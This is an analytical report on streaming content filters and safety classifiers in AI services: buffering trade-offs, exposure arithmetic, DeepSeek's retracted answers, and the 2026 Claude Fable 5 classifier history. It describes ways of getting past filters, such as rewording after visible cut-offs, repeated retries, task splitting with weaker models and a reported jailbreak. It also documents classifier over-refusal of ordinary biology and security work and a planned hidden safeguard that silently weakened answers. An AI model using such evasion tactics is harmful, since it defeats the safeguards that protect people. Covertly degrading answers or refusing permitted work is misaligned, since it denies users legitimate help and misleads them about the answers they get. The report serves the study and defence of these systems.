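### Two settings for the same filter

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter text from OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud. By default, the service collects the model's text in a buffer, runs the filter on it and releases it in chunks. Microsoft does not give the buffer's size. A customer can instead choose the "asynchronous filter", which sends each token to the user immediately and checks the text in the background. A warning then arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 250 tokens. Microsoft recommends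 the default for public chatbots in regulated industries. It advises customers who choose the asynchronous filter to have their own software remove harmful text already on the screen.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers the same choice for its Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode holds one or more chunks of the response until the scan finishes. The asynchronous mode shows chunks immediately, and AWS warns that users may see inappropriate content before the scan finishes. This mode also can't mask sensitive information such as a phone number, presumably because the user may see it before the filter finds it. For agents built on Bedrock, the default interval between checks is 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*.

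NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers can add to many different models. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it checks 200 tokens at a time by default. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the filter can judge a sentence that spans two chunks. When a developer turns on streaming, the toolkit by default shows users each chunk before checking it. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that objectionable text "might have already been sent to the user" by the time the filter blocks it, and makes the developer responsible for handling that.

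Developers have reason to prefer the asynchronous filter because it is faster. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, is for developers whose Azure text arrives slowly and in big chunks. It passes on a fix from users, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. In November 2023, Microsoft offered that filter only to trusted customers who had applied and been approved, but any customer can now choose it.

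### Calculating the wait and the exposure

If the service holds each chunk until the filter has checked it, the first words arrive later by about:

extra wait = tokens per check ÷ tokens per second + time per check

If the service shows the text first, the user sees the rest of the chunk in which the harm begins, plus whatever the model writes during the check:

harmful tokens shown = harmful tokens in that chunk + tokens per second × time per check

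Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, as in the earlier example, and each check takes 100 milliseconds. The table assumes that harmful text is equally likely to begin anywhere in a chunk, and that the filter recognises it at the next check.

| Tokens per check | Extra wait if the service holds text | Harmful tokens shown if it doesn't, on average | Harmful tokens shown, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
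| 12 (about 50 characters) | 0.3 seconds | 11 | 17 |
| 20 (about a sentence) | 0.5 seconds | 15 | 25 |
| 50 | 1.1 seconds | 30 | 55 |
| 200 | 4.1 seconds | 105 | 205 |
| 300 | 6.1 seconds | 155 | 305 |

NVIDIA's sample settings include 50 tokens for a fast product that shows text first, and 300 for a cautious one that holds it.

With 200-token chunks, the pharmacist would wait about 4.6 seconds for the first words instead of half a second. After that she would hardly notice the filter, because each chunk contains about 150 words, which take more than half a minute to read, and the next chunk arrives four seconds later. The last word of the answer is only 0.1 seconds late, provided that the model keeps writing during the checks. A developer could shorten the initial wait by making only the first chunk small, but the filter would then have little text to judge in its first check.

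NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, averaged over 20 requests, the first token of GPT-4o's answers arrived after 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The streaming runs showed text before the filter checked it, so the 0.55 seconds includes no wait for filtering.

Most of the wait in the table is spent filling the chunk, so a faster filter helps mainly by making more frequent checks practical. Kelp, the small attached network described earlier, could check all 600 tokens of an answer in about a quarter of a second. Wei and colleagues' detector checks every token before release. As a compromise, the filter in *PGuard* reports a score only once every few tokens. Some versions still update their memory at every token, so each score reflects the whole answer so far. NeMo's filter receives only the current chunk and the 50 tokens before it, and NVIDIA warns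 that with small chunks it may miss violations spread over several chunks.

Checking every token before release still doesn't stop all leakage, because a filter may need to read a good deal of harmful text (about 69 tokens in the earlier example based on Wald's test) before it has enough evidence to block the answer. A service could use a rolling delay, showing each token only after the filter has read the next 69, which would delay the start of the answer by 1.4 seconds. Fixed chunks protect text less evenly. In a 200-token chunk, the filter reads 199 more tokens before the first one is shown, but none beyond the last.

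### Holding only the suspicious answers

If a user seems to be violating its policies, OpenAI may hold that user's answers while it runs extra checks, then stream only the answers that pass. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks the user's identifier from its models altogether, and it currently has no way to unblock an identifier.

OpenAI listed two triggers for the extra checks on GPT-5.6, a model from 2026: the content of the current request or answer, and a large number of recent biology or cybersecurity requests that looked risky. The second trigger could slow every request from the account, even on unrelated subjects. Users could avoid the wait by retrying with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* now covers ChatGPT as well as the company's programming products.

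This approach makes the average delay look small. If 1% of requests take ten seconds longer (invented figures), the average added delay is only 0.1 seconds. But a toxicologist whose account has triggered the checks might wait ten seconds for every answer. OpenAI also does not hold back everything it later blocks. It says that customers whose data it does not retain can receive an error about its cybersecurity policy in the middle of a stream.

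### About 75 words on the screen

Laboratory results give a rough idea of how much text a user would see before a block if a service displayed its output without delay. The 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm, the dataset for the Streaming Content Monitor, average about 416 words. Li and colleagues reported an average stopping point 18% of the way through an answer, by which time about 75 words would be on the screen.

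The spread around that average is wide. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens (42 words of an average-length answer) and over 80% within the first 30% (125 words). In the worst cases, it reacted only at the end of the answer. At 50 tokens a second, a rolling delay of about 3.3 seconds would keep users from seeing any of those 125 words.

Some of the 75 words are probably harmless. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an answer begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then turns to a guide for people who want to do it anyway. A filter that stops the answer at that point leaves mainly the disclaimer. But the estimate covers only the answers that the monitor caught, and the user would see the missed answers in full.

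How much this exposure matters also depends on the reader. At 50 tokens a second, 75 words appear in about two seconds, in which someone might read about eight of them. If the product deletes the text as soon as the filter flags it, a child who came across it by accident sees very little, but an attacker who records the stream keeps all 75 words.

### Harms that fit in a few words

A password is leaked once its last character appears, and an insult may be a single word. *NExT-Guard* describes harm reaching a user as soon as a single unsafe token does. Stopping the rest of the answer doesn't help in such cases, but even a short delay can, because a filter that recognises passwords can catch the whole password while it is still in a 20-token buffer.

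Other harms grow with the amount of text. Microsoft illustrates its asynchronous filter with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". In the sample output, the flagged passage runs from character 65 to character 1,056, so almost 1,000 characters may already be on the screen when the stream stops. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, its promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, might not cover material that the filter flags only after it has been sent to the user.

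A long procedure may be nearly useless if it breaks off early. Suppose it has ten steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of working out any missing step himself. If the filter stops the answer after two steps, he has a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸) of completing the other eight, compared with a 50% chance of completing the procedure if it stops after nine. This invented example assumes that every step is equally hard, but an answer that opens with a summary or a list of ingredients might give away the one thing he couldn't have found himself.

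The right buffer depends on the harm. Short secrets need a short buffer and a filter that recognises them immediately. For a long laboratory protocol, the developer can show a harmless introduction, but the filter must act before the difficult step appears.

### Answers that users watched disappear

The clearest public examples of retracted text come from political censorship in Chinese chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported in January that when users asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it began typing out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else.

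PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square 'Tank Man' Photo* (2025) quotes the text DeepSeek displayed before one such block. The user had asked which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. DeepSeek wrote 25 words before the block and had given the photograph's name, "Tank Man", by the eleventh word. The rest of the answer could have added only background.

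In tests for Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, one answer appeared in full before an error message replaced it. The same prompt in a new chat produced a complete answer that stayed on the screen. But when the testers asked directly what had happened during the massacre, R1 declined at once. DeepSeek's product therefore seems to have refused some questions immediately and applied a later, less reliable check to its answers to others.

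*Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report on censorship in Chinese chatbots, also describes a comparison of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin that appeared and then vanished. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports that text appeared and then disappeared twice when researchers questioned nine models about feminism in China on 17 November 2026.

When asked whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts, DeepSeek displayed its reasoning and progress on screen. A screenshot taken a few seconds after the question shows that it had already called the question sensitive, found 29 search results and opened five pages, including reports of accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism". A filter that checks only the final answer would leave such reasoning visible.

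These blocks concerned political speech, and a safety filter could cover different subjects, but any product that shows text before checking it can fail in the same way. A user who sees an answer deleted also learns that the model was able to give it. This encourages an attacker to keep trying, which would not happen with a model that never learned the subject.

### Trying again after a cut-off

A visible cut-off helps an attacker, because the place where the text stops suggests which passage triggered the filter. The attacker can reword the related part of the request and see whether the next answer gets further. If the service holds the whole answer until the filter has checked it, the attacker learns only that the answer failed.

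Some providers reveal more than the position. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories that accompany a refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio". The category helps an honest developer find out what went wrong, but an attacker also learns which classifier to work on. To discourage large-scale attacks, Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in biology. It does so only in categories where it measures few false positives. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the request and the text already sent.

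An attacker might also try to continue the answer from where it was blocked. If each attempt gave him 75 new words, he could assemble a 416-word answer in six attempts. This should be harder in practice. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, because the refusals will otherwise continue. The attacker could paste the fragment into a new conversation, but an exchange classifier would read it there, and the next part of the answer would begin in the middle of the harmful material.

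A user could also repeat the request and hope that the filter misses once. The largest version of the Streaming Content Monitor missed about 2.8% of harmful answers. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one miss would be about 43%. Attempts with the same prompt are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but the DeepSeek answer that survived on the second try shows that repetition can work. Holding text back before showing it doesn't prevent this. The provider has to notice the repeated attempts and slow or block the account.

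### The costs of having nothing to retract

Removing knowledge from a model avoids the choice between delaying output and letting users see text before it is blocked, but it adds work during training and makes mistakes slower to correct. A developer can change a filter's threshold without retraining the model, but restoring missing knowledge requires retraining or supplying the facts some other way.

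Restricting access moves the delay to before the first request. A researcher who wants OpenAI's trusted access has to apply, and approval is not automatic. She may wait much longer for permission than she would have for a filter.

Switching a user to a weaker model can delay the answer or expose text before a block. If Anthropic's classifier declines a request before any text appears and the customer has set up a fallback, the user sees nothing from the blocked answer but waits through the failed attempt before the first word arrives. If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, the user keeps the text already shown, and the weaker model continues from it. If the customer has not asked for streaming, Anthropic leaves out the partial text and the weaker model starts over.

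After another model takes over, Anthropic's system normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to it for about an hour, to avoid repeating the failed attempt. In the Claude apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. One flagged request can therefore withhold the stronger model from a series of harmless ones. For example, if the pharmacist's question about botulinum toxin triggers the filter, the weaker model might also handle her next request, to draft a staff rota.

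## Claude Fable 5 in 2026, from a broad block to a narrower one

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers that watch for dangerous subjects. Since that release, flagged requests to Fable models have gone to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In April, Anthropic had also limited its previous model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, to such a group. It hoped to release similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

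### Most of biology goes to an older model

Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, meaning large-scale attempts to copy the model by training a competitor on its answers. When a classifier fired in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal by default and had to set up the fallback themselves, as Anthropic (2026) explained in the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks.

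Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer trusted that approach, partly because it feared that well-funded groups would use its models for dangerous research, and partly because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The new models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. That skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

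Fable 5 therefore sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The hospital pharmacist's question about botulinum toxin would have gone there, and so would a pupil's question about natural selection.

The knowledge stayed in the weights, so Anthropic could serve the public and its vetted partners with a single model. This also left a risk that no classifier can reduce. Anthropic conceded in the system card that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered biology abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

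### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than for any earlier launch.

In terms of the threshold τ, a wider margin means a lower setting. Suppose a classifier gives a request a 10% probability of being harmful. A filter with a threshold of 50% lets it through, while one with a threshold of 5% blocks it, although nine in ten such requests are harmless. (These figures are invented.)

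The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak that only partly works. If a rewording gets his request just past the classifier, he may reach only material inside the margin, which is probably harmless. To get something dangerous, he needs a jailbreak that works much further from the boundary.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of work.

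| Kind of work | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
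| Benign | Debugging, patching known flaws, responding to a break-in | Allow it, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it did not intend the classifier to block that use, so the list affects how to read its statistics. For example, a penetration tester attacks an organization's systems, with permission, to find weak points. When Fable 5 declines to help, the classifier has worked as planned, though to the tester it is an over-refusal.

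Anthropic estimated in August that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, and it judged that a broad block was better for most users than no model.

This is a fairly strong argument against waiting. A biologist whose question fell back to Opus 4.8 got an answer from a model she could already use, so a delay would have gained her nothing, and everyone else would have lost Fable in the meantime. It is a weaker argument that Anthropic needed such a broad rule. That depends on how dangerous the unfiltered model was and how well a narrower classifier would have worked in June. Few outsiders could check either, since Anthropic chose who could test Mythos 5.

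### Under 5% on average, nearly everything in biology

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions that the classifiers disrupted by mistake must have been lower.

Some users can be blocked almost entirely even when the average fallback rate across all users is low. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and every one triggered a fallback, those sessions would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

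Outside testers found that fallbacks and refusals were concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results from around the time of the launch. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

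Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore answered about 38% of the GPQA questions correctly in Fable's place, so the fallback was still very useful to anyone who only wanted the right answer.

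The fallback was more disruptive on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and the software sometimes switched models partway through. The agent passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable handled alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

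Testers also complained that they could not easily tell which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time, so even a careful score applies only to the classifiers in use that week. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because of the 30-day retention rule.

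### A test with school exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the classifiers on harmless questions from MMLU, the general exam. It used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Each question was sent separately through Claude Code with a request for only the letter of the right answer, and a program recorded whether Fable 5 answered or returned an error.

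| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so a fault in the questions or the software is unlikely to explain the blocks. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how many phases can exist at equilibrium in a mixture of three components.

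Half the questions came from subjects close to biology or chemistry, so the 36% does not estimate how often the classifiers block questions in ordinary use. In those four subjects they blocked 43 of 60 questions, a result so uneven that chance is unlikely to explain it. The finding that they blocked school biology more often than virology is less certain. If the true rates were equal, all four unblocked questions would still fall in the same subject about 10% of the time. The test also used only one program at one point in time, apparently before Anthropic narrowed the biology rules in August.

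Its result for computer security seems to contradict Vals AI's report of refusals on nearly every cybersecurity question. The type of question probably explains the difference. MMLU tests textbook concepts, and Anthropic's list puts education and well-known security practices in the benign category. A benchmark that involves finding or exploiting a flaw would fall in the stricter categories.

Practitioners saw mistakes in cybersecurity too. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so at least some of those blocks were false positives by the company's own definition. Lee was describing his initial tests and did not say how often it happened.

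A standard over-refusal test would have missed all this. Anthropic described over-refusal as very low when it launched Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that in a later test without the extra classifiers, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The classifiers, rather than the model itself, caused most of the trouble.

### A safeguard that users could not see

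Fable 5 launched with another restriction, aimed at people building their own advanced AI models. It covered work such as designing the chips and software used to train large models. Anthropic worried about speeding up rival developers who might lack similar safeguards.

In this case there was no notice or fallback. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively. It planned to do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

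Developers have a reasonable case for hiding a safeguard, because a hidden one can stay narrow. A visible block helps attackers work out how to reword their requests. To compensate, the developer may have to block a wider range of requests, which affects more harmless users.

But a hidden safeguard also affects users whose answers it leaves unchanged. An engineer who gets a poor answer about training software can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer on purpose. The safeguard would have affected only about three requests in 10,000, but anyone working in the field would have had reason to doubt the results. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Filtering the training data can also leave users unsure whether a poor answer is a mistake or deliberate.

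Many researchers were angry, and within two days Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction on the subject. By 11 June it had rewritten the system card, and requests of this kind now visibly fall back to an Opus model.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

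The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do everything Fable 5 had done in the report. In its view, the researchers had reached routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models. Anthropic also reported that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined both the old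 and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block unfamiliar techniques. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

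Anthropic withdrew access in a day, but only by shutting out every legitimate user along with the people the order covered. The new classifier took about two weeks, and its side effects fell mainly on programmers. Removing the model's ability to find software flaws from its weights would have been much harder, because that ability depends on the same knowledge as writing software well.

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also began drafting a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw. In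 December 2021 it would have been serious if no other tool or model could find the flaw then, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects it. Such a scale might have helped the government and Anthropic agree sooner on how serious the June report was, but scoring still requires judgement, and Anthropic is helping to write a scale that would rate jailbreaks of its own models.

### Narrower rules from August to November

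Anthropic announced on 7 August that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Users could now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

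All this took 59 days from the launch and did not require retraining Fable itself, as restoring filtered knowledge probably would have.

Changes to the cybersecurity safeguards came next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the September models as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

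Part of that improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, the finished files that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The distinction is rough, because some honest researchers examine compiled programs too.

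The company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier can allow both because it gives fewer harmless requests a suspicious score. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive programming than Opus 5 did.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

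Fewer blocks could also mean more missed harms. The strongest evidence against this is for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, which caught every harmful example in Anthropic's evaluation and held up about as well as Fable 5's against an automated attacker. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside companies Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on the safeguards and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did obtain one by splitting the task and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Gray Swan, another security company, used an automated attacker on 200 harmful and dual-use questions and got useful information on two of them.

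Anthropic published less about the other updates. It checked that the August biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, and it said Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those of 5.1. In neither case did it give a figure for how many harmful requests get through.

### Why the percentages do not multiply

It is tempting to combine the three announcements. If 15% of the blocks remained after August, 40% of those after September and 45% of those after November, then:

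0.15 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.027

Fable would now block 97% fewer requests than in June. But the three percentages count different things.

| Update | Reported reduction | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August, Fable 5 | About 85% | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products |
| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per session, for some users |
| November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% | Blocks in the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork |

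The reductions can't simply be multiplied together, because the August update did not reduce cybersecurity blocks and the September figure does not cover biology. Suppose the classifiers blocked 1,000 requests in June, half in each subject. The August update leaves 75 of the 500 biology blocks, and Fable 5.1 leaves 200 of the 500 cybersecurity blocks, for a total of 275. Fable 5.2 then removes 40% of the remaining biology blocks and 60% of the remaining cybersecurity blocks, leaving 45 and 80. The total is now 125, a reduction of 87.5% since June. Multiplying the reductions as if each applied to both subjects would give only 27.

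The equal split is a guess, but it fits the published figures fairly well. The last step in the example cuts blocks from 275 to 125, a drop of about 55%, which is what Anthropic reported.

Even 87.5% may be too high. Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier in July, and a comparison with the June launch would leave out the extra blocks from that classifier. Users also change their habits. Biologists who gave up on Fable in June may have come back in August with harder questions, and some security professionals may have switched to an Opus model before asking anything sensitive.

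Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions for Fable 5.1. This is probably the August improvement again rather than a further reduction, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

### One interruption in a long session

A programming agent may call the model hundreds of times during one task, and the classifiers check every call. False alarms therefore add up over a session much as they do over the tokens of a long answer.

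If the classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless calls, or one in 2,000, the chance of at least one interruption over 300 calls is 1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰, or about 14%. The 0.05% rate matches the share of live traffic that one of Anthropic's earlier filters for weapons questions flagged, but it is not a measured rate for Fable.

| Calls in the session | Chance of interruption at 0.05% per call | The same, with 55% fewer false positives |
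|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 300 | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 20.2% |

To keep the risk at 1% over 300 calls, the classifiers could wrongly flag only about one call in 30,000.

The same arithmetic applies to the launch figure. Suppose exactly 5% of sessions had a fallback, all of these fallbacks were mistakes, and every session contained 20 calls. The rate per call would then be about 0.26%, and a session of 300 calls would have a 54% chance of an interruption. Anthropic's figure could therefore be accurate even if the classifiers often interrupted people with long tasks.

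These calculations assume that calls are independent, which is unlikely within a single project. An agent working on a web shop will probably make no calls that look suspicious, while one maintaining login software may trigger the classifiers repeatedly. For a given rate per call, fewer sessions would then be interrupted than the table shows, but those sessions would be interrupted several times.

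If the software has a fallback, an interrupted agent continues with a weaker model and may still finish the job. Otherwise, the call returns an error. According to the MMLU measurement, a single error of this kind can stop the whole session when several agents work together.

### What stays blocked and who can unblock it

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic did not publish separate cybersecurity capability results for Fable 5.1 because the block made its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

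Better classifiers alone will not allow Anthropic to unblock these subjects, because a security team and a criminal can send the same request. Anthropic wrote in July that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Its verification programmes are meant to provide that information.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program or a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic vets applicants and gives those it accepts a model with more permissive safeguards in their field. It planned to separate access by field from the start. In June it proposed giving biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones still running, so that a vaccine laboratory would not also get a model that could help it break into computers.

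The programmes opened gradually. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, vetted life scientists could already use Mythos 5.1, while security professionals were limited to Opus 5 and had been promised Mythos in the near future. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans to expand the cybersecurity programme, along with a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

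Companies can also benefit from Mythos without joining the cybersecurity programme or having direct access to the model. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos, to scan their code for flaws and suggest patches for a person to review.

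## How other developers combine withholding and filtering

OpenAI has mostly left dangerous abilities in its models and put several layers of checks around them. In the summer of 2025 it adopted heavier safeguards for biology, first for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and then for GPT-5. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the step a precaution. GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model with cybersecurity safeguards of this kind, which built on those it had used for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model.

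### A quick check of the topic, then a slower one of the content

OpenAI described the main filter in the system card for GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. The filter has two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether a message concerns one of the guarded subjects. If it does, a second model, the "safety reasoner", compares the answer with a written list of risks and blocks the answer if it falls in a high-risk category.

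The hospital pharmacist's question about botulinum toxin would probably trigger the first tier, but that alone would not block the answer. The second tier blocks help that makes dual-use laboratory work easier, such as improving a method for growing a toxin, and she isn't asking for that. A broad topic classifier does little harm here because it only determines what the slower model checks.

OpenAI tested the whole system on difficult examples, some from real traffic and some synthetic, and published its recall (the share of harmful cases it caught).

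| Subject | Checking requests | Checking answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures presumably count a case as caught if either check flags it, since they are higher than the figures for each check alone. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, together they would miss about 1.3% of the biology cases (0.123 × 0.103) and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases. They missed 5.2% and 19.4%, so a case that gets past one check is more likely to get past the other. In cybersecurity, checking the request as well as the answer raised the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point.

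With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also introduced classifiers that read the model's activations, much like Anthropic's probes. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check reviews the content, then either resumes or blocks the answer. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. It used them in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not in the cheaper Luna.

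The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the model OpenAI released in September, plus a monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself. This monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if, for example, the agent starts deleting files without being asked. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent.

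### Answering the safe part of a question

A trained refusal is usually all or nothing, which works poorly for dual-use questions. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", which trains the model to judge its answer rather than the request. Training penalizes answers that break the safety rules, and penalizes more serious breaches more heavily. It rewards safe answers for being useful, either by meeting the request or by explaining what the model can't provide and offering a safe alternative.

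A model trained this way could tell the pharmacist how the toxin blocks nerve signals and how the antitoxin works, without explaining how to culture the bacterium. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful on dual-use questions than its earlier model o3, which it had trained to refuse. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

Later system cards show how much the balance between withholding and filtering has changed from one model to the next. The table gives OpenAI's results for biology questions with the separate monitors switched off.

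| Model | Severe requests answered safely | Dual-use requests answered safely | Harmless requests not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

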